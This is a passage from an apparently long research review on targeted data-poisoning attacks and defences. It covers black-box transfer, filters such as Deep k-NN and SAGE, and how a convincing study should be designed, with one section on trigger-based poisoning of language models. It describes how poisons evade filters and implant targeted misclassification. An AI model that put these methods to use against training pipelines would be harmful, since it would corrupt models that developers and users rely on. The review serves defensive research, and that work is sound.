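| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 3.3 points | 6.7 points |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | Detecting cancer in tissue images | 79.1% | 11.0 points | 15.3 points |

The transformer and CLIP's extractor were about as vulnerable as the ordinary ResNet-50. The tissue task was the easiest to disrupt, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because tissue images differ so much from ImageNet's photographs. That fits the benchmark's finding that targeted attacks did better when the extractor had not learned the victim's classes. But the tissue task also had only two classes and 5,000 training images, and either could have made it easier to attack.

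They didn't test poisons computed for one extractor on another. The results therefore apply to a black-box attacker only if they have guessed the extractor. For a single target, the white-box work with frozen features is still the better guide. In that work, Shafahi and colleagues needed one poison and a change of 2/255.

### Language models

Most poisoning attacks on language models rely on triggers, as image backdoors do. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest design, in which the attacker alters examples and also changes the output attached to each one. Early triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf", and later ones were subtler, such as a particular sentence structure.

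The review uses the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the test input unchanged, as targeted clean-label attacks do. According to Fendley and colleagues, attackers who change neither training nor test inputs rely on changing training labels or tampering with the training procedure. An attacker who can only contribute correctly labelled examples can do neither. Their framework also allows attacks that alter training examples but not the test input, which are the most like the image attacks. It treats clean labels as a separate property, so an attack with an identity trigger may or may not have them.

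An attack that needs no trigger may still target more than one input. One of the review's examples of a poison set is every text that discusses political issues. An attack on a whole topic gives the model many related examples to learn from, whereas the frog in the image experiments was one photograph that the victim model never trained on.

Success with triggers is poor evidence that an attacker could change a language model's answer to one chosen, unmodified prompt using only plausible training examples, because a trigger gives the model a repeated pattern to learn, as it does in image backdoors. Fendley and colleagues add that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, so even the attacks that work may not be black-box.

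### Noise, augmentation and outlier filters

A victim may also use a defence that the attacker doesn't know about. Random crops and flips are the mildest example, since developers already use them to improve accuracy. In Geiping and colleagues' grey-box tests, they seriously hindered gradient matching only when the attacker hadn't prepared for them. Those tests covered only ordinary augmentation, so they don't show how well heavier augmentation would work as a defence.

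Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model. In its standard form, the victim caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. Poisoning relies on many small changes to the model in the same direction, and the noise can mask them.

Geiping and colleagues tested a variant of differentially private training against grey-box poisons on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Bringing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced the victim's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The defence was also weaker against an attacker who knew how much noise the victim would add. However, they capped the gradient of each whole batch, while standard differentially private training caps each example's gradient. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of noise, and the standard method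 might give a different trade-off.

They also tried a filter that removes images whose features are unusual for their class. In this test, 2,000 of the 5,000 base-class images were poisons, again computed on the victim's own architecture. When the filter removed 500 images, it caught an average of 248 poisons, compared with the 200 expected from removing 500 at random. Gradient matching doesn't need to place poisons far from their class, so they don't stand out the way feature-collision poisons can.

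### Filters that compare training images with each other

The Deep k-NN defence compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from the most common one. This is well suited to detecting feature collision, because a ship image altered to sit among frogs keeps its correct label, "ship", while most of its neighbours are labelled "frog". The victim doesn't need a set of images already checked for poison.

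Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare Deep k-NN and several other defences with a new one that does use checked images. The victim starts with a small verified set, by default two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, converts every image to a feature vector. SAGE then estimates the probability that training image i is a poison:

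$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\tau \, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big)\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\tau \, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big)}$$

The sums run over the verified images. g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and sim is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors. A larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

For example, suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all twenty clean images. Its score is about 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, its score would be about 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

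Han and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and 20 trials per attack. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope were white-box attacks on a frozen ResNet-18. Gradient matching was a grey-box attack on ResNet-18 models trained from scratch. The table gives the attacks' success rates at a bound of 8/255.

| Defence | Feature collision (white-box) | Bullseye Polytope (white-box) | Gradient matching (grey-box) |
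|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% or less |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| EPIC, which drops images with isolated gradients | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how clean they appear | 15% | 25% | 20% |

SAGE was the most effective defence and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The differences among the better defences are uncertain, since one success in 20 trials changes a rate by five points. Feature collision rarely worked even without a defence, so its column is weak evidence of how well any of the defences work.

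The cost in clean data varied much more. These are the averages for gradient matching in the same test.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 844 | 482 | 89.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 205 | 19 | 89.7% |
| EPIC | 19,405 | 58 | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 24 | 89.1% |

The Deep k-NN result is hard to explain. The defense removed 0.4% of the training set, including only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell by five points. Meta-Sift removed only 24 poisons, with similar results.

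Losing so few poisons shouldn't normally defeat an attack of this kind. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in all five runs even when the victim trained on a random half of the data. Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons chosen from a set of 5,000 worked slightly better than 500 computed on their own, so MetaPoison's poisons can work without the rest of their set. Even if the filters happened to remove the most influential poisons, that wouldn't explain the loss of accuracy. A difference in how Han and colleagues trained the defended and undefended models could explain both the attack's failure and the loss of accuracy, although they don't describe one. If so, the table overstates how much the filtering itself achieved, for SAGE as well as for the others.

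SAGE's results on frozen features are more convincing. It found all 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons at 8/255, and accuracy dropped by less than one point. On TinyImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials with SAGE and in six of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The confirmed poisons are also hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this type. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of the poisons, they would need about 1,400 random inspections on average to find two. SAGE also wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when the clean examples it was given weren't balanced across the classes.

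None of these tests of filters or noise used black-box poisons, so the results may not apply to them. If an attacker computes collisions on the wrong network, many of the poisons will still lie among ordinary images of their own class in the victim's feature space. Deep k-NN will keep these poisons, but they will do little harm, so its detection rate could fall without making the victim less safe. SAGE filters images using its own feature space, so it might remove poisons that would have failed anyway. But its extractor is built on a ResNet-18, the same architecture the attackers used in the CIFAR-10 tests, and it is unknown how well SAGE detects poisons computed on a very different network.

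## What would a convincing black-box study have to measure?

In their 2020 survey, Goldblum and colleagues listed the open problems for poisoning attacks that don't alter the test input. Attackers in published tests knew too much about the dataset. Many attacks failed when the victim's training settings changed, poisons were often visibly altered, and few researchers had compared attacks under the same conditions. The survey also called for faster attacks on models trained from scratch and for goals broader than misclassifying one image. Researchers have since worked on all of these problems, but mostly one at a time.

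The survey's claim that existing attacks assume knowledge of the whole dataset was already too broad. Shafahi and colleagues had assumed an attacker who knew the model but not the training data, and Zhu and colleagues had tested surrogates that shared no images with the victim. Much of the later work on this problem concerns backdoors. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker has training examples only from the class it wants the model to predict. Its other images come from classes that don't appear in the victim's data, such as photographs of other people when the victim is training a face recogniser. In *DFB* (2023), the attacker knows only one of the victim's classes and has none of the victim's training data. Research on evasion has a similar weakness. According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), most tests of evasion attacks on unseen models use surrogates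 and victims with overlapping training data, which misrepresents how well the attacks would work in practice.

There is more evidence on training settings. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, poisons made on ResNet-18 by gradient matching succeeded against 73.1% of ResNet-18 victims trained with SGD, 80.2% of those trained with Adam and 58.4% of those trained with Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training images. The SGD figure is well below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with the same poison share and perturbation bound. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* attributes the difference to longer training, because its victims trained for 160 epochs and the original ones for 40. The sharpness-aware version of the attack raised the success rate by five to eight percentage points under every training method, and by similar amounts on three architectures the attacker had not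 used.

The same paper includes a test of smaller perturbations. These are grey-box rates on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim.

| Perturbation bound | Gradient matching, 1% poisoned | Gradient matching, 0.2% poisoned | Sharpness-aware version, 1% poisoned | Sharpness-aware version, 0.2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 72.9% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| 8/255 | 35.4% | 26.8% | 48.4% | 31.5% |
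| 4/255 | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% | 11.2% |

At 4/255, where changes are hardest to see, both versions usually failed even though the attacker knew the architecture.

The common benchmark partly solved the problem of fair comparison. Xu et al. and Chen et al. have both used it. Chen et al. also tried the broader goal of getting a whole species of bird misclassified. With 20 photographs of the species, their attack succeeded on 51–71% of the other photographs, depending on the model's architecture, but the attacker knew the architecture.

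### Removing one item of knowledge at a time

A black-box failure is hard to interpret when the attacker lacks several pieces of information at once. A better design would keep the victim fixed and change only what the attacker knows, which takes eight tests for a victim that fine-tunes a pretrained network.

| What the attacker lacks | How to remove it | Test to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Compute the poisons on the victim's own pretrained network | None |
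| Weights | Use surrogates with the same architecture and other random starts | Full knowledge |
| Architecture | Use no surrogate from the victim's family | Missing weights |
| Pretraining data | Train the surrogates on another collection with other classes | Missing weights |
| Training recipe | Train the surrogates with another optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs | Missing weights |
| Fine-tuning data | Give the attacker only the images it will alter | Full knowledge |
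| Exact target | Give the attacker other photographs of the same object | Full knowledge |
| All of these | Combine the changes | Full knowledge |

The third column matters because an attacker who doesn't know the architecture or the pretraining data can't have the weights either. Researchers who compared those tests with the full-knowledge test would attribute a drop in attack success to the architecture when the missing weights alone might explain it. Victims that train from scratch have no pretrained weights, so for them the comparison starts from the second row.

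The augmentation test by Chen and colleagues shows why a study should keep the victim the same when it compares right and wrong guesses. Success was 57 points lower when only the attacker used augmentation than when both attacker and victim did, but the victim changed between those two tests. With the victim held fixed, guessing wrong about augmentation lowered success by about 46 points if the victim didn't use it and 27 if it did.

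The last row is necessary because separate losses may not combine predictably. In the same paper, an attacker who wrongly assumed no augmentation kept 70% of the matched rate on ResNet-18, and poisons computed on VGG11 kept 89% of it. If the two losses multiplied, an attacker with both handicaps would succeed about 56% of the time. Nobody has published the combined test, and the real figure could be much lower because poisons that barely work after one change may fail after both.

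The recipe should also include how images are processed before training. When Chen and colleagues compressed the training images as JPEGs, the attack's success rate fell from 90.13% to 0.07%, and the model's accuracy fell by about eight points. A victim might compress images just to save space.

Xu and colleagues point out that targeted attacks usually replace clean images with altered copies. A real attacker could normally only add images. Replacement is easier for the attacker because each poison also removes a clean example that would have worked against the attack. In the test with all knowledge removed, the attacker should therefore add its own photographs and leave the rest of the dataset intact.

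### Which victims and which surrogates?

The victims should come from architecture families that the surrogates don't include, since a new ResNet isn't very unfamiliar to an attacker who already has three others. One way to arrange this is to choose several families, such as plain convolutional networks, residual networks, networks designed for phones and transformers, and hold out each in turn as the victim. Rotation also guards against a lucky pairing, because successful transfer from one architecture to another is weak evidence of transfer in the reverse direction.

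Testing more targets doesn't make up for testing only a few architectures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 poisons had an average success rate of 22.7% on three other architectures, with individual rates from about 10% to 41%. If those three were a random sample of all the networks a victim might use, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from zero to about 63%. Even unlimited targets wouldn't narrow this interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between architectures. With eight architectures and the same spread, the interval would extend about 13 points either side of the average.

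The attacker should have an ensemble, since anyone can download many pretrained networks, and a realistic one would contain several architecture families. Adding copies of a single architecture did little for transfer to other families in Chen and colleagues' benchmark runs. Going from one ResNet-18 surrogate to four raised gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 55% on ResNet-18, but the rate only went from 36% to 37% on MobileNetV2 and from 8% to 7% on VGG11. The study should publish the full list of networks and report separate success rates for victims whose family is in the ensemble and those whose family isn't, because the first rate mainly measures how well the ensemble covers the architectures a victim is likely to use.

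The researchers also have to choose the ensemble before they see results on the test victims. Chen and colleagues picked the surrogate that transferred best, which is reasonable for comparing objectives, but a real attacker couldn't choose that way. Using a separate set of practice victims to make the choice would solve the problem.

### A curve over poison count and perturbation bound

Comparing two attacks at a single poisoning budget can hide a difference between them or create a false one. Xu and colleagues give an example of a hidden difference, though between easy and hard targets rather than two attacks. When they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 to get dogs misclassified, gradient matching succeeded at similar rates on the easy dogs (98.8%) and the hard ones (96.3%). At 0.1%, the rates were 66.2% and 26.3%.

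The budget may also affect how much success the attacker loses by not knowing the victim. With ResNet-18 surrogates and a bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded on 42.9% of VGG11 victims in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, more than half its rate on ResNet-18. In the benchmark, at 8/255, it succeeded on 8%, less than a fifth of its ResNet-18 rate. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a larger perturbation may be more likely to affect every network. Testing three bounds and four poison counts on the same victims would show whether the budget has this effect. The study should state each budget as a number of images, a share of the dataset and a share of the base class.

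The perturbation bound limits how much each pixel can change, but it doesn't measure whether people would notice. To test whether the labels are clean, researchers could mix poisons with untouched images, ask people to label them all, and then ask which look altered. An attack that works at 16/255 but that most inspectors notice poses a different threat from one that works at 4/255 without anyone noticing.

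### Two controls

Some targets will get the attacker's label without any poisoning. Researchers can measure how often this happens by training victim models on clean data and recording their predictions for every target. This takes little compute because the same clean models can be reused across attacks. Fifty can serve as the control for thousands of targets, whereas each poisoned model usually tests only one.

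The study can then subtract this clean-victim rate, estimated earlier at about 2.5% for the benchmark's unseen victims, from the poisoned victims' rate. It could instead drop every target that clean victims get wrong, but that removes the images that are easiest to attack and makes the attack look weaker. It is simplest to report results both for all targets and for only those that clean victims classify correctly.

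The second control is to test the same poisons on a white-box victim, the network on which the attacker computed them. If they fail there too, the poisons are weak, and their failure on an unseen network doesn't show that missing knowledge was the cause. If they work there but fail on the unseen network, either the attacker lacked necessary knowledge or the unseen network is hard to poison. The full-knowledge test distinguishes these explanations because the attacker computes its poisons on the unseen network itself. When the victim is trained from scratch, the nearest equivalent to a white-box victim is a new network with the surrogate's architecture.

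Dividing the black-box rate by the white-box rate gives the share of success that the attacker keeps. The rates reported by Schwarzschild and colleagues for fine-tuned CIFAR-10 victims give these ratios:

| Attack | Black-box | White-box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, 25 poisons | 8.5% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Feature collision on an ensemble, 250 poisons | 69% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, 25 poisons | 9.5% | 10% | 0.95 |

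In the black-box setting, Bullseye Polytope keeps a tenth of its success and ensemble feature collision keeps most of it, although the ensemble may have included the victims' architectures. The backdoor attack fails about nine times in ten on every victim. Because it had so little success to lose, it would rank as the best black-box attack of the three if judged only by the share of success it keeps.

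Ratios of small numbers are also unstable. The benchmark's appendix lists the same backdoor at 4% black-box and 2% white-box, which would make the ratio 2. Even if we accept the main table's rates, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.95 runs from about 0.5 to 2. A ratio is therefore useful only when reported with both absolute rates and the clean-victim rate. Subtracting the estimated clean rates before dividing would lower Bullseye Polytope's ratio from 0.10 to about 0.07.

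### How many targets?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of two attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each attack needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[\, p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) \,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent targets. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 targets per attack. For 7% and 8.5%, the benchmark's black-box rates for Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, it gives about 5,000. With the benchmark's usual 100 trials, a study can reliably tell 7% from about 20%, but not from anything much closer.

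Using the same targets for both attacks, as the benchmark does, can reduce the number of targets a study needs. In the best case, the stronger attack succeeds on every target where the weaker one does, and about 150 targets are enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one. If the two attacks succeed on unrelated targets, sharing targets doesn't help and the study still needs 430. The targets should also be chosen at random, because some images are much easier to poison than others.

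A result of zero successes needs the same care. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so zero successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. On TinyImageNet, Schwarzschild and colleagues found no successes for Convex Polytope against victims trained from scratch, but they ran only 25 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. Even a 3% rate could matter to an attacker whose poisons reach many victims. If 100 victims trained independently, the attacker would have a 95% chance of fooling at least one.

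### When 200 outcomes count as fewer

The benchmark reports Bullseye Polytope's black-box rate as 8.5% with a standard error of 1.97 points. That matches the usual formula for 200 independent trials, √(0.085 × 0.915 / 200). But there were only 100 sets of poisons, each tested on two victims. A set that works on one victim because its target is easy will probably work on the other too, so the second result adds less information.

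With m victims per set, N outcomes in total and a correlation of ρ between outcomes from the same set, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} \, \big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

| Correlation between the two victims | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error | 95% interval for 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.97 points | 4.6% to 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 2.42 points | 3.8% to 13.2% |
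| 1 | 100 | 2.79 points | 3.0% to 14.0% |

At the highest correlation, the interval nearly reaches the estimated clean rate of 2.5%. The paper doesn't report how often a set fooled both victims, which readers would need to estimate ρ. It also calculates standard errors inconsistently. Bullseye Polytope's 10.5% on TinyImageNet has a standard error of 3.06 points, which matches 100 trials, but 100 single outcomes can't produce a rate of 10.5%.

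The problem is greater for from-scratch training, where researchers often train eight victims on each poisoned dataset. In the gradient-matching experiment from Xu and colleagues, the average success rate was 78.94%. If the victims were independent, all eight attacks would succeed only 15% of the time, but they did so for 58.67% of the combinations of target and label. That figure, together with the 17.44% of combinations where fewer than 40% of attacks succeeded, puts the correlation ρ between about 0.3 and 0.8.

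At those values, Geiping and colleagues' design of ten targets with eight victims each is equivalent to only 12 to 26 independent trials, not 80. The standard error of a 90% success rate would then be about 6 to 9 points instead of 3.4. For a fixed amount of computing, it is best to train one victim for each of many targets, unless computing the poisons takes much longer than training the victim. If ρ is 0.5 and the poisons take 50 times as long as the victim, about seven victims per target is best. The frozen-feature setting is closer to this case because the victim trains only one layer.

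### What the study would cost

Fine-tuning experiments can take little compute. Xu and colleagues needed about 100 seconds on one GPU for each Bullseye Polytope attack, so 430 targets would take 12 hours. An ensemble takes much longer. Aghakhani and colleagues reported 47 minutes per target with 18 surrogates. At that rate, 430 targets would take 14 GPU-days, and all eight knowledge tests would take about 112.

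From-scratch experiments on CIFAR-10 took Xu and colleagues up to 1 hour 40 minutes. If that covers one set of poisons and one victim, 430 targets would take 30 GPU-days, and the 5,000 needed to tell 7% from 8.5% would take almost a GPU-year. The benchmark trains its victims for 200 epochs rather than their 40, which could make training take five times as long. Even with the shorter training, running seven knowledge tests at every combination of three bounds and four poison counts, with 430 targets each, would take about seven GPU-years for a single attack.

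A staged design would avoid most of that cost:

1. Run all eight knowledge tests on victims with frozen features, using about 430 random targets and one budget. Then measure the full curve for only two of them, full knowledge and no knowledge.
2. Try the most successful attacks on victims that update every layer or train from scratch, with 100 targets and one victim per target. At the from-scratch cost above, each condition takes about a week on one GPU. Drop an attack if its highest plausible rate is too low to matter.
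3. Repeat the few remaining comparisons with at least 430 new targets and new victim architectures, after publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan.

The third stage needs new targets because the attack that did best in the second stage probably did so partly by luck. Ideally, one team would compute the poisons and another would choose and train the victim models without revealing how. The second team could also add a defence that the first doesn't know about.

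### Results that would change the picture

A study needs more data to show that an attacker's missing knowledge makes no difference than to fail to find a difference. With 430 targets per condition, a study could show that two success rates near 50% are within ten percentage points of each other. Showing that they are within five would take about 1,700 targets per condition. The researchers should choose the margin in advance.

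| Open question | What current results suggest | Result that would change that view |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker need a surrogate from the victim's family? | Usually, though some surrogates carry over well | A fixed ensemble keeps at least half its full-knowledge success on most of eight or more excluded families |
| Does keeping the training data private protect the victim? | Partly | Surrogates trained on another collection with other classes do as well as surrogates trained on the victim's data |
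| Can the attacker ignore the training recipe? | No, a wrong guess about augmentation alone can be costly | One set of poisons stays within ten points of its matched rate across optimisers, augmentations and training lengths |
| Can poisons carry over and still look clean? | Rarely at 4/255, even on a known architecture | Success on unseen families is well above the clean-victim rate, and inspectors can't pick out the poisons |
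| Does the attacker need the exact picture? | Not if it has several photographs of the object | Success falls to the clean-victim rate when the test photographs show a new place and new lighting |
| Can an attacker who lacks all of this still succeed? | Unknown, because nobody has removed everything at once | More than 10% success above the clean-victim rate would make the threat practical, and no success in 430 trials would put the rate below about 0.7% |
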